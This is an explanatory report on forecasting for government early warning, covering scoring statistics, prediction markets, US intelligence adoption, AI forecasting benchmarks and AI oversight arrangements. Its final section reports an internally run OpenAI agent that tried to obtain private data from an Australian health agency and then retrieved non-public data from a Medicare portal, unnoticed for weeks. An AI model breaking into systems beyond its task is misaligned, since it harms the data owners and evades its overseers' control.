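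This difference can change a planner's decision. If preparing for the event costs $3 million and would prevent a $100 million loss, it is worth doing at any chance above 3%. A government that believed the 1% forecast would not prepare and, if the true chance were 5%, would be $2 million worse off on average.

Luck easily hides so small a gap in scores. On any one question, the forecaster who says 1% does worse by 0.0776 if the event happens and better by 0.0024 if it doesn't. If d is the gap between the forecasts, here 0.04, the standard deviation of this difference is 2d√(p(1 − p)), or 0.0174. Over n independent questions the better forecaster's expected lead is nd², and its standard error is √n × 2d√(p(1 − p)). The lead reaches two standard errors when

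n = 16p(1 − p) / d² = 16 × 0.0475 / 0.0016 = 475

So it takes about 475 questions, on which about 24 of the events would happen.

The logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, penalises confident misses more heavily. The forecaster who says 1% scores ln(0.05/0.01) = 1.609 lower than the one who says 5% if the event happens, and ln(0.99/0.95) = 0.041 higher if it doesn't. If the true probability is 5%, the first forecaster loses an average of 0.0413 per question relative to the second, with a standard deviation of 0.360. Detecting that difference at two standard errors takes (2 × 0.360 / 0.0413)², or about 300 questions.

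The RAND platform scored 298 questions in its whole life. Even if every one had concerned an independent event with a 5% chance, the gap would have been about 1.6 standard errors on the Brier score and just under two on the logarithmic score. In fact the questions had widely varying probabilities, and many were related to one another. (The earlier figure of about 180 questions for RAND's lithography panel came from a looser test, an average lead of 20 to 1 in likelihood. The two forecasters here would meet that test after about 73 questions.)

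Rarer events require many more questions. If the true chance is 1% and the forecast is 0.2%, also a fivefold underestimate, the formula gives 2,475 questions. Ordinary events need large samples too. Bosse and colleagues mention the difficulty of telling a 70% forecast from a 60% one, which by the same formula takes 336 questions when 70% is right. *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades* (Grimmer, Knox and Westwood, 2024) describes the same problem for election forecasters. But a tournament can easily find hundreds of ordinary questions, while it can't find hundreds of independent technology shocks.

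Small tournaments often rank the wrong forecaster first. If 20 independent questions each have a true chance of 5%, there is a 36% chance that none of the events happens. In that case, a forecaster who said 1% every time scores better than one who correctly said 5%, and a government choosing advisers from the leaderboard would pick the one who underestimated the risk.

ACE largely avoided rare events. Tetlock and colleagues explain that IARPA chose questions about events that its question-writers thought had a 10% to 90% chance of happening, so that skill would make a difference. This was a sensible way to find good forecasters quickly, but it would have excluded many of the questions a government needs for early warning, because people usually give technology shocks low odds beforehand.

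### Yes/no bets and real exposure

A probability also leaves out how much damage an event would do. Nassim Taleb, a former options trader known for his work on extreme events, and Philip Tetlock make this argument in *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure* (2013). They distinguish "binaries", which have a yes/no payoff, from "vanilla" exposures, whose gains or losses vary with what happens. They argue that real-world exposures are mostly vanilla, and that yes/no bets capture them poorly because extreme events and model errors barely affect such bets. Taleb complains in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs* (2019) that researchers too often substitute one for the other.

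Suppose two technologies each have a 5% chance of causing more than $1 billion in damage. Suppose also that, once damage passes $1 billion, the chance that it exceeds $x billion is 1/x^α, so a smaller α means a fatter tail. Damage in those cases averages α/(α − 1) billion dollars, which is $1.5 billion if α is 3 and $11 billion if α is 1.1. Both technologies get the same yes/no forecast, and the same Brier score if the outcome is the same, but cases above $1 billion contribute $75 million to expected damage for one and $550 million for the other. Small errors in α also matter when α is close to 1, because lowering it from 1.1 to 1.05 raises the average from $11 billion to $21 billion.

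Taleb and other critics later dismissed superforecasting research as a "masquerade". Tetlock and colleagues reply that they set out to improve probabilities on questions that resolve quickly, as IARPA had asked, and not to estimate the size of catastrophes. Those probabilities can be useful whether or not they help with extreme risks. They also argue that people guarding against catastrophe need probabilities too, if only to dismiss far-fetched fears. Without them, anyone with a frightening story could veto genetically modified crops or the Large Hadron Collider.

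Their strongest point is about false alarms. In their illustration, superforecasters who catch half of the real threats wrongly flag about 16% of the harmless ones, while ordinary forecasters who catch the same share wrongly flag about 31%. If one suspected threat in 20 is real, superforecasters raise about 6 false alarms per hit and ordinary forecasters about 12, a difference that would save an intelligence agency a lot of work. If one in 1,000 is real, even superforecasters raise about 320 false alarms per hit.

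This assumes that superforecasters keep their advantage when events are rare. Tetlock and colleagues expect the benefit of their methods to shrink towards zero as events become rarer, and said in 2022 that nobody had tested teams of superforecasters on such risks. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which began a few months later, was a partial test. The superforecasters had better general records than the specialists but gave a weaker warning on the AI questions.

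Tetlock and colleagues agree with their critics that estimating extreme risks requires different methods. They suggest asking forecasters for continuous distributions and scoring those logarithmically. Evidence from the MATH benchmark suggests that this approach would also suit technology shocks.

### A million resolved contracts

In October 2026 the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) published a much larger study of calibration. Michael Gilead's team at Tel Aviv University analysed 1,014,122 forecasts from Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus, covering ten years and twelve subject areas, with horizons from hours to years. Events that the platforms gave a probability of p% happened about p% of the time, according to the abstract quoted in Tabarrok's *Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (2026). The preprint, *The knowability of the future*, had concluded that the future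 may be "statistically knowable earlier and more broadly than often assumed". The published abstract drops that claim and adds that the platforms do not provide certainty about individual events.

The forecasts were already well calibrated after the first quarter of a contract's life, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026), an Israeli news report on the study. Accuracy then improved mainly because participants got better at distinguishing events that would happen from events that would not. Good calibration at that stage is encouraging for early warning, although a quarter of a contract's life may be a few hours or most of a year.

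A million forecasts also provide less evidence about unusual events than one might expect. Servan-Schreiber found that 88% of 347,373 Kalshi markets were priced between 45% and 50% at the midpoint of their lives. Most of these were short, recurring contracts designed to have nearly even odds. If the PNAS sample has a similar mix, its overall result mostly describes contracts unrelated to technology shocks.

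Decker (2026), in *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?*, objects that calibration is a poor standard, since a market that gave every sports team a 50% chance of winning would be perfectly calibrated. Decker compared the markets' Brier scores with those of rival forecasts. Except against sports betting odds, the markets consistently beat their rivals, including an Uppsala University model of combat deaths, so they contain information as well as being calibrated.

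There is much less scoring data on technology. Servan-Schreiber reports average Brier scores of 0.103 on Polymarket and 0.192 on Kalshi for science, technology and health markets that had close counterparts on other platforms. His percentages imply only about 28 and 37 such markets, on different questions, so the gap may mean little.

NEWSru.co.il reports that the platforms in the study overestimated the probability of events involving technology, military conflict and international relations, and underestimated the probability of election events. This bias and the mostly low AI benchmark forecasts can both be true, because many technology contracts presumably ask whether a company will launch a product or meet a deadline, and companies often miss deadlines, as SciCast's questions showed. Suppose traders give each of 1,000 technology events a 20% chance and 150 of them happen. The traders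 overestimated the events on average, even if three of the 150 were shocks that they should have rated far more likely. An official who corrected for the bias by lowering every technology forecast would improve the average score but weaken the warning about those three shocks.

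## Why did forecasts so seldom change decisions?

Few officials in the US intelligence agencies ever saw the crowd forecasts. One interviewee told Samotin and colleagues that only 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports had cited the classified Intelligence Community Prediction Market, or one report for every 9,500 to 19,000 of its forecasts. The agencies circulated the Good Judgment Project's training module, but none of the interviewees knew of any attempt to put forecasts made with the ACE tournament's polling methods into a finished report.

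Eisenhower heard the Sputnik warnings and weighed them against other aims, but most of these later forecasts probably never reached anyone who had a decision to make.

### What the interviewees blamed

Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 national security professionals between June 2021 and May 2022. Their jobs ranged from regional analyst to National Security Advisor, and the median interviewee had spent 12 years in government. All of them had used or knew about the market or the ACE project. The researchers sorted the answers under five possible obstacles, and one person's answer could count under several.

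| Obstacle | Share of interviewees | Typical complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Bureaucratic politics | 60% | Analysts gained nothing by using the forecasts, and no office was responsible for them |
| Lack of interest | 56% | Decision-makers did not see how to act on a numerical probability |
| Ignorance of the platforms' accuracy | 48% | Analysts and their readers did not know the track record |
| Difficulty of use | 8% | Busy analysts had no time to try a new platform |
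| Lack of transparency | 8% | People distrusted an unfamiliar method |

The first obstacle is partly status. A market gives a junior analyst's trade the same weight as a senior analyst's, which is awkward for people who have built careers on their expertise. Numerical forecasts also leave a record of who was wrong. Philip Tetlock told a conference in June 2026 that high-status experts have little reason to give explicit numbers, because "the best they can do is tie" (Harvard Kennedy School, 2026).

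In a University of Pennsylvania white paper, *A Roadmap to Implementing Probabilistic Forecasting Methods*, Ciocca, Horowitz and Rosen (2022) report that most of the officials they interviewed preferred percentages to words such as "likely". This seems to conflict with the complaint about lack of interest, even though the two papers share an author and seem to draw on the same interviews, since both report 25 of them and quote some nearly identical answers. The findings are compatible if officials like percentages for stating likelihood but doubt that a particular forecast bears on their own choices.

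Some analysts knew nothing about the market's track record. One former analyst had assumed it was for bored colleagues who "did not have an actual job". But some doubt was reasonable. Samotin and colleagues treat it as settled that the market was more accurate than written intelligence reports, but Mandel disputes this. Analysts who worked on technology also had almost no evidence that crowds could foresee a technology shock.

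The percentages in the table are less precise than they look. They come mainly from a question about how to turn new forecasting projects into permanent programmes, so an interviewee who said that a project needs a senior sponsor could be counted as citing lack of interest. Only one or two interviewees separate the top three obstacles. The gap between those three and the other two is much larger, though few interviewees may have used the platforms enough to find them awkward. The researchers found most of the interviewees through their contacts in forecasting, so the interviewees probably thought better of the platforms than most analysts did.

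### What the technology agencies wanted

Sylak-Glassman and colleagues at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that works for the US government, had already interviewed possible customers at 11 federal agencies, including the CIA, the Air Force's research office and the Commerce Department bureau that handles export controls. The agencies wanted help keeping up with existing technology more than they wanted forecasts.

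Almost all the respondents relied heavily on experts they knew. Many said they would use a computer-generated forecast at most to check or support a trusted expert's opinion, though a few preferred software because they thought it free of human prejudice. One pointed out that nobody can question a computer model or hold it accountable for a bad forecast. The same objection applies to a crowd's forecasts, because an official can't call in several hundred anonymous volunteers and ask them to explain their reasoning.

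The researchers found no case in which the person who worked closely with a forecasting tool also made the decision. In the simplest arrangement, one person produced and analysed the forecast and another decided. In others, the forecast went to a separate analyst, then to a junior decision-maker and then to a senior one, and each could add other information. Respondents described technology forecasting as a way of staying aware, not as an input to a particular decision. So even an agency that valued a forecast would struggle to identify afterwards what the forecast had changed.

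The forecasts' time ranges didn't match the agencies' needs either. Agencies that fund research, such as the Air Force office, planned 5 to 20 years ahead when choosing projects, but most tournament questions closed within two years. Short questions suited agencies that had to respond to technologies close to use, such as the export-control bureau. But those agencies often started work only after something had happened, such as a sharp fall in a technology's cost or a series of company takeovers.

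IARPA commissioned this study to improve its forecasting tools, and the study appeared in March 2016, nine months after the agency stopped funding SciCast. A survey of customers would have been more useful before SciCast opened, when George Mason's team could still have written questions to inform particular agencies' decisions.

### How the programmes ended

The classified market closed because no agency would take it over. The National Intelligence Council, which writes assessments on behalf of all the intelligence agencies, ran it for a time, then handed it back to IARPA. IARPA's leaders decided that running a mature system was outside their research mandate, and the funding expired in 2020. This account comes from one of Samotin and colleagues' interviewees. As late as June 2022, Ciocca and colleagues listed the market without a closing date.

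They describe the wider problem with a Pentagon phrase, the "valley of death". A research agency funds a new tool until it has shown that the tool works, but the agencies that might use it want a more mature product than the research agency will fund. They add that forecasting was also held back because several programmes had no clear intended user, and because a forecast is harder to show to a policymaker than a stealth aircraft.

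IARPA's funding for SciCast ended in June 2015. Neither IARPA nor George Mason University appears to have published a reason, and the research contract may just have expired. The team could not find another sponsor, which fits the same pattern.

The closure of RAND's platform is the least explained. In May 2025 RAND still wanted it to become the world's leading crowdsourced forecasting enterprise on policy questions (RAND, 2025), and it was still showing forecasts that December. It closed within the following twelve months. The notice on RAND's archive page says that the programme has ended but gives no date or reason.

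The officials whom Ciocca and colleagues interviewed had expected better, giving an average 74% chance that the US government would adopt a crowd forecasting platform within five to ten years. At the time, the National Intelligence Council had just announced a new forecasting effort, and INFER's public site was to be the first of three platforms, the other two for government staff. The ten-year window runs until 2032, so the forecast could still come true. Scoring it would require defining "adopt", since the agencies had already run a market for ten years without using it much.

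### Has a scored forecast ever changed a decision?

Ciocca and colleagues present Britain's Cosmic Bazaar as a possible model. They report that by November 2021 it had collected 19,000 forecasts from more than 1,000 people across the government. Getting that many civil servants to take part is an achievement, but the paper gives no accuracy scores and names no decision that the forecasts affected.

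The RAND Forecasting Initiative's review of 2024 is more specific about who used the forecasts. RAND's information warfare researchers used them to study how Russian propaganda might affect Germany's 2025 elections. An unnamed US government sponsor asked for forecasts on security hotspots to make decision-makers more aware of unlikely events with large effects. The researchers studying Chinese lithography said the results would help inform policy proposals. These are all uses in research or briefing, and the review does not identify any decision that the forecasts changed.

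After ten years of the classified market, its supporters apparently had no story they could tell of an accurate forecast that had affected a senior official's decision. Secrecy may hide some successes, and officials seldom write down which advice changed their minds. But the people who ran these platforms had every reason to publicise a good example. One of Samotin and colleagues' interviewees advised them to find a few such stories, because they would persuade analysts better than any study of accuracy.

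The closest documented case of forecasts changing decisions is in health, where NICE took up nearly all of the Innovation Observatory's warnings about new medicines. Those warnings carry no probabilities, so they aren't scored forecasts like those in tournaments. They led officials to act because NICE already had to appraise new medicines and needed to know which ones were coming, whereas the prediction market had no user with a similar need.

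### The sceptics' case

Sceptics doubt that better forecasts would have changed much even if officials had read them. One interviewee told Samotin and colleagues that most important foreign policy choices don't depend on whether the chance of an event is 20% or 40%. That is true of some decisions. A protective measure that costs a tenth of the loss it would prevent is worth taking at either probability, but one that costs 30% of the loss is worth taking only at 40%. Forecasters can't tell whether such a difference matters to a decision unless somebody has worked out what the options cost.

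Samotin and colleagues also cite experiments in which small differences in probability, roughly 30% versus 35%, influenced national security professionals' decisions. These results suggest that officials can use precise numbers when they get them, but can't show whether the forecasts on a platform are about the right things.

Another interviewee thought that forecasting tools made analysis "more accurate rather than more useful", because their designers asked about whatever they could measure. Some supporters of forecasting now agree. The Federation of American Scientists memo makes the same criticism of IARPA's tournaments, and Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, told the Harvard conference that researchers should start from questions policymakers care about instead of the academic literature. Most tournament questions ask only whether something will happen,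 but a minister deciding whether to restrict exports of a chip wants to know what the restriction would do.

Sceptics also argue that reasons matter more than numbers. One interviewee reported that officials struggled to interpret a probability without the logic behind it, which neither the market nor the ACE programme summarised systematically. Forecasters on the RAND platform and its predecessors wrote 183,752 rationales, but no official could have read them all, so someone would have had to summarise them. However, only two of the 25 interviewees blamed a lack of transparency for the forecasts' neglect. The lack of summaries probably made the forecasts less useful to the few people who looked at them, but it probably explains less about why so few people looked.

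### The reformers' proposals

The simplest reform is to require analysts to use the forecasts. Sixty per cent of Samotin and colleagues' interviewees thought analysts should have to mention a relevant crowd forecast and explain any disagreement with it. Opponents feared analysts would treat this as a formality. Ciocca and colleagues suggest a milder rule that would let analysts ignore the platform but require them to give reasons if they disagreed with its forecast. However, an analyst who ignores the platform can easily avoid finding out about a disagreement.

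Ciocca and colleagues also want reports to give percentages. Since 2015 the intelligence agencies' standards have tied certain words to ranges of probability. "Likely" means 55% to 80%, so a reader can't tell whether the analyst means slightly better than even or four chances in five. When the interviewers asked officials what "moderately likely" meant, most answers fell between 50% and 75%.

Many interviewees trusted a senior sponsor more than rules to get forecasts used. They argued that if a senior official asked to see the crowd forecast in the President's Daily Brief, analysts would soon start supplying it. This is plausible, but the programme would then depend on that official staying in the job. The National Intelligence Council was about as senior a host as the prediction market could have had, and it still gave the market up.

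Other proposals try to tie the questions to decisions. The Federation of American Scientists memo recommends that officials help write the questions, that forecasts go into regular briefings, and that someone later review how they affected decisions. That review would supply the evidence that is now missing. The memo suggested two organisations that could run such a programme, but one of them, the RAND Forecasting Initiative, has since closed.

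*Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, a joint RAND and Metaculus paper by Agachi, Pasternak Jørgensen and Hickman, takes a similar view. It accepts that narrow forecasting questions are not very useful in isolation. In the proposed method, officials choose a topic, and a team writes scenarios and breaks each one into drivers and observable signals. The signals become forecasting questions, with priority for those from which officials would learn most. When a question resolves in a surprising way, the team revises the scenarios, and it briefs officials early enough in their planning cycle for them to use the result. The early steps closely resemble Foretell's question clusters. The revisions and timed briefings go further, but they would need staff for as long as the scenarios remain in use.

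In *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft*, a RAND paper published in May, Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro (2026) propose fitting forecasts into the structured techniques that analysts already use to test their reasoning. In red team analysis, for example, a group argues from an adversary's point of view. An analyst could put a probability on the adversary's most likely move and check it later. The paper presents forecasting as an addition to established methods, not a replacement, which should reassure analysts who fear for their standing.

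This approach fits what Sylak-Glassman and colleagues heard, that analysts want to interpret a tool's output before it goes to a decision-maker. It does less about incentives, which interviewees blamed most often. A forecast inside a familiar technique still leaves a record of who was wrong, and analysts who aren't rewarded for being right have little reason to want that record. Nobody has tested any of these reforms by introducing it in only some offices and comparing the results, so the case for each still rests on interviews and argument.

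## Can AI forecasters widen what a government watches?

Good forecasters are scarce, which limits how many questions a government can have answered to inform officials' decisions. If machines could do much of the forecasting, a government could follow far more questions than any of its tournaments did. IARPA tried using machines this way before language models were good enough to help.

### The Hybrid Forecasting Competition

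IARPA launched the Hybrid Forecasting Competition in August 2017 to combine human judgement with statistical models (IARPA, 2017). Two contractors built rival systems. Raytheon BBN, a defence research company, had a contract worth $14.5 million, according to Intelligence Community News. The University of Southern California led the other team, which built SAGE. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues, 2023) describes its largest trial, which ran from April to November 2019.

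The trial's 398 questions stayed open for between two weeks and eight months. They covered subjects such as battle deaths, flu cases and exchange rates, and one asked for the price of gasoline in Nairobi that November. The forecasters came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and earned $20 a week for making at least five forecasts. Of these, 547 used SAGE and 538 used a separate platform that showed no charts or machine forecasts.

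In SAGE, researchers randomly assigned people to three groups. The first saw a chart of past values where one existed, the second also saw a statistical model's projection, and the third could adjust the model. SAGE then averaged the human and machine forecasts. On questions with a time series, one machine forecast had the same weight as the forecasts of eight average people.

SAGE's best method had a Brier score of 0.3065, compared with 0.3398 for the other platform's best method (on the 0-to-2 scale). The improvement is about 10%, which matches the figure on IARPA's *Hybrid Forecasting Competition* page for the whole programme. But the machines may have contributed little to it, because SAGE's best method also used the other platform's forecasts and so drew on twice as many people. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that better averaging of the other platform's own forecasts would have produced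 31% of the gain. Adding the SAGE users' forecasts would have brought this to 97%, and adding the machine forecasts to the average supplied the last 3%. Some SAGE users had already seen machine forecasts, and their combined forecasts were 6% more accurate than those of users who had not, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The machines were more useful for covering many questions with few people. When the researchers randomly deleted forecasts, accuracy fell less if the average included a machine forecast.

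Only about 45% of the questions had an obvious time series. The team built special models for elections and leaders' resignations, but most of its other methods for the remaining questions were inaccurate or covered very few of them. A time-series model cannot project an event that has no history, and its forecasts go wrong when conditions change in a way the data do not yet reflect. Such a model would have helped little with SciCast's question about a graphene antenna.

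### How the current tests work

Language models can read a question in plain English and search for relevant news, so they can forecast without a time series. The most accurate systems add further steps. The company Cassi AI's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models and has another model use those models' reasoning to produce the final probability.

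ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's ongoing test, automatically collects two kinds of questions (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024). A program writes dataset questions by filling in templates from databases of conflicts, economic statistics, share prices and Wikipedia figures. One example is whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10%. Market questions come from Polymarket, Manifold, Metaculus and the RAND platform. The test releases a new set every two weeks, and AI developers have 24 hours to answer it.

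In July 2024, superforecasters were clearly more accurate than the best model, which matched members of the public. Two years later, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. For Cassi's system the p-value was 0.41, so a gap of that size could easily be due to luck. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, recounts that in 2025 the statistician Nate Silver predicted AI would need 10 to 15 years to match top forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen said one or two.

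ForecastBench's index runs from 0 to 100, and always forecasting 50% scores 50. By October 2026, superforecasters scored 68.9, the best AI systems 68.8 and the public 62.8 (Harford, 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). Language models without special tuning scored just over 61. The specialised systems therefore gain a lot from the searching and averaging built around the models.

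The 39 superforecasters in this comparison answered once, in July 2024, and the AI systems have answered different questions since then. The institute adjusts for differences in question difficulty, but acknowledges that the adjustment becomes less reliable with time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters worked mostly alone and barely updated their forecasts, although the ACE tournament showed that teams do better. Good Judgment sells superforecasting, but the objection is sound. The institute announced a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

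Metaculus runs a fairer comparison, in which people and machines answer the same questions in the same months. It has ten professional forecasters ("Pros") answer about 100 questions per tournament and compares their combined forecast with that of the ten best bots. It chooses the bots by their results on other questions, so it does not favour those that were lucky on the shared ones. The spring 2026 tournament had 297 scored questions, 99 of them shared with the Pros. The subjects included elections, nuclear risk and AI. Typical questions were how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI would file to go public by mid-March.

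| Tournament | Bots' score against the Pros | Clear win for the Pros? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The score is essentially a difference in logarithmic scores, multiplied by 100, and zero means equal accuracy. On a yes/no question, a score of −20 means the bots gave the actual outcome a probability of about 57% when the Pros gave it 70%, while −0.26 would mean 69.8% against 70%. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports a p-value of 0.935 for the summer gap, so the tournament can't show which side was better. Four of the ten Pros still beat every bot, down from nine in the spring.

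### Do the scores come from copying market prices?

On ForecastBench's market questions, forecasters see the market price from ten days before their forecasts are due. A system that repeated the price would look like a skilled forecaster. Good Judgment points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown.

Dominus (2026) calculates in *The Copier Line* that repeating the displayed price would have scored 70.9 on the index in August 2026, matching or beating 204 of the 273 leaderboard entries. The institute's own baseline models scored 68.1 with the price in their instructions and 51.5 without it, barely better than always forecasting 50%. So for ordinary models, the price accounted for almost all of the apparent skill.

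The best forecasters did add something to the prices they saw. Cassi's system scored 76.6 and the superforecasters, who had also seen the prices, scored 75.6. A stricter test compared every entry with the price on the day forecasts were due, which was more recent than any they had been shown. Of 527 entries, 442 were significantly worse than that price. Only Cassi's system and the superforecasters were clearly ahead of it, but their lead was not significant after correcting for the number of entries tested.

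This matters more for early warning than for the leaderboard, because a government would want AI forecasts most on questions nobody has thought of, and those have no market price to copy. The most useful leaderboard for a warning office would be the one for models that forecast without the price, but the institute told Dominus that it plans to retire that leaderboard.

### When a forecast costs almost nothing

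Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that hiring superforecasters for one problem costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. Even the Mechanical Turk workers in IARPA's trial earned about $4 per required forecast. At that rate, ten new forecasts a day on each of 1,000 questions would cost $14.6 million a year, about as much as Raytheon's whole contract.

de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, estimates that a language model can do in half an hour the research that would take a skilled forecaster a week. De Neufville works with Preseen, an AI forecasting company, and so has an interest in the comparison. For one tournament question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic, and for another it followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travels. Few government offices could assign an analyst to either.

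A warning office could use AI forecasters to rerun thousands of questions every night and have its analysts review only those whose probabilities had changed. In November 2024, an overnight rerun could have taken DeepSeek's preview of its R1 model into account by the next morning, though nobody knows whether its forecast would have been higher than that of the crowd on RAND's platform.

Officials could also ask an AI system why it gave a probability and what would change it. Harford sees a drawback, because part of the value of a forecasting exercise comes from experts and decision-makers working through the problem together.

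### Machine-written questions

Forecasts that are easy to produce do not help if nobody asks the right question, but programs can write questions too. The program that Bosse and colleagues built started mostly from news articles, while ForecastBench's templates generate a question for every series in a database, whether or not anyone is interested in it.

Suppose that in 1985 a government had used a template like that to ask whether each technical record would rise by at least 10% within two years. The questions would have covered the highest temperature at which any material superconducts, even if nobody had thought of copper oxides, the materials that broke the record in 1986. Forecasters would probably have thought a 10% rise unlikely, but an office watching the answers would have noticed the jump at once. ForecastBench has no such questions because none of its five databases is a collection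 of technical records.

Templates can only cover quantities that someone already measures. In 2019 no database recorded how many kinds of writing a single program could handle, so a template would have missed much of what made chatbots important. A program could look for new quantities in papers and patents, as FUSE looked for new terms, but FUSE mostly found terms whose use was already rising.

Long lists also create work. If an office follows 10,000 questions and each has a 1% chance of resolving Yes within a year, about 100 will resolve Yes, even if every forecast is perfect. Somebody has to decide which of those matter.

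### Conditional questions and long horizons

Ministers often want to know what a policy would do, for example whether China would build its own lithography machines sooner if export controls were tighter. AI companies already sell such conditional forecasts. But staff at the Forecasting Research Institute told Alexander that when they tested AI systems about a year ago, the systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The researchers think that AI has improved but is still worse than top superforecasters, and they are preparing a better test. ForecastBench includes paired questions, which ask about every combination of two events, but only AI systems answer them because paying human experts to do so would cost too much.

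Even a good conditional forecast may not answer the minister's question. If governments tighten controls when China is already close to a breakthrough, tighter controls will tend to precede breakthroughs without causing them. The institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game, to test whether AI can tell when one event causes another and when it only precedes it. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes, which they can't do with history.

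The long-range accuracy of AI forecasters is also unknown. ForecastBench collects forecasts on its dataset questions at eight intervals from a week to ten years. Its first round was in July 2024, so the longest interval with results so far is one year, and the first three-year forecasts come due in July 2027. Some market questions have run longer, but 33 of the 90 that superforecasters answered in 2024 were still open in August 2026. All of Metaculus's comparisons use questions that close within months.

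### Rare events and breaks in trend

Half of ForecastBench's market questions have a price within five percentage points of 0 or 100%, so traders consider their outcomes nearly certain. These questions provide little evidence of whether an AI system can tell a 5% chance from a 1% chance. Testing that takes hundreds of independent questions. AI systems could answer that many in a night, so a proper test is now feasible, but nobody has assembled a suitable set of questions.

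Metaculus tells dozens of models in its standard prompt that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo "since the world changes slowly most of the time". This is good advice for a high average score, but it lowers the probability the models give to any abrupt change. Independent bot-makers write their own prompts, which may differ. Metaculus also ranks models only on forecasts from their first year of use, because accuracy tends to fall as the training data get older. This decline suggests that searching for recent news does not fully make up for outdated training data.

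### Do AI forecasters share their errors?

An average of many forecasts beats a single one because independent errors cancel out. If each forecast's error has variance σ² and any two errors have correlation r, the variance of an average of n forecasts is

σ² × (r + (1 − r)/n)

With r = 0.1, averaging ten forecasts cuts the variance to 19% of σ², and averaging a thousand cuts it to 10%. With r = 0.6, ten forecasts cut it to 64% and a thousand only to 60%. Adding forecasters can't bring the variance below rσ².

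Language models are likely to share errors because their training data overlap and many bots use the same news search service. No study has measured how correlated their errors are on questions about abrupt change. The nearest evidence comes from the Metaculus tournaments. In spring 2026, teams of two to ten bots scored about −2 against the Pros, better than the top bot's −4.51, but larger teams did worse. In the summer, a pool of all 274 bots scored −12.08. Weak bots explain at least part of that decline, so it doesn't show how much the good bots' errors overlap.

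IARPA's trial was more encouraging. The scores of its best statistical model and its best average of human forecasts had a correlation of only 0.3 across questions, so they tended to do badly on different questions, and combining them protected against some of the worst errors. But those models used only past values. Language models learn from what people write and may copy the human consensus, including its mistakes. A government that bought forecasts from three AI companies might in effect get the same forecast three times. Moving their average closer to 0 or 100 percent, as the Good Judgment Project did with its volunteers' forecasts, would then make it overconfident.

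### AI forecasts of AI progress

Human forecasters have mostly underestimated AI performance on benchmarks, and a machine that forecast it better would be valuable to a government. There is little public evidence on whether any machine does. Metaculus's spring tournament included questions on AI, but its analysis compares bots and Pros by question format instead of by subject.

Alexander reports that in summer 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. In September, OpenAI produced a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem. Some of the experts Alexander interviewed doubt that AI progress is unusually hard to forecast, and one question can't settle whether they are right. But the AI forecasters gave no more warning than the human ones, even though they were forecasting the abilities of systems much like themselves.

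## What should an AI early-warning system in government look like?

By late 2026, several governments could test advanced AI models or receive reports about them. The table lists the main arrangements, none of which requires anyone to forecast.

| Arrangement | What happens | How the government learns |
|---|---|---|
| US access before release | A June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary framework for companies to share top models up to 30 days before release | Measures |
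| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, UK AI Security Institute | Government staff test models by agreement with the developers | Measures |
| EU computing threshold | A developer notifies the European Commission within two weeks once training passes 10²⁵ operations | Measures an input |
| EU scientific panel | Independent experts can send the Commission a reasoned alert about a general-purpose model | Waits for an expert's suspicion |
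| EU incident duty | Developers of the riskiest general-purpose models report serious incidents "without undue delay" | Waits for reports |
| California incident duty | Large developers report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | Waits for reports |

The EU's computing threshold comes closest to an early warning, because a developer knows roughly, before training a model, how much computing it will need. Under Article 90 of the EU's AI Act, alerts from the scientific panel can lead the Commission to demand documents or run its own tests on a model, but someone on the panel has to suspect a problem first.

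The two testing bodies do the most direct measurement, but they are small. The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) concludes that these bodies and the independent evaluators lack the resources to keep pace with AI companies.

Testing before release also comes late, because companies use new models internally first. Anthropic's charts separate internal access to its Mythos Preview model from the model's release. If a government gets access to a model 30 days before the public, the company may already have spent months using it to build the next one.

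### Three months to hear about a break-in

On 19 June 2026 an AI agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI was running the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get private data from another Australian health agency, then retrieved both public and non-public data from the Medicare portal. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

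Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and messages tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what followed the breach. Senior officials learned of it 92 days after it happened.

| Period | What was happening | Days |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | Nobody had noticed, until OpenAI reviewed billions of past agent runs | 54 |
| 12 August to 10 September | OpenAI had documented the breach but had not told Australia | 29 |
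| 10 to 19 September | Services Australia, which runs Medicare, had OpenAI's email, but the prime minister's office and the national cyber security officials did not know | 9 |

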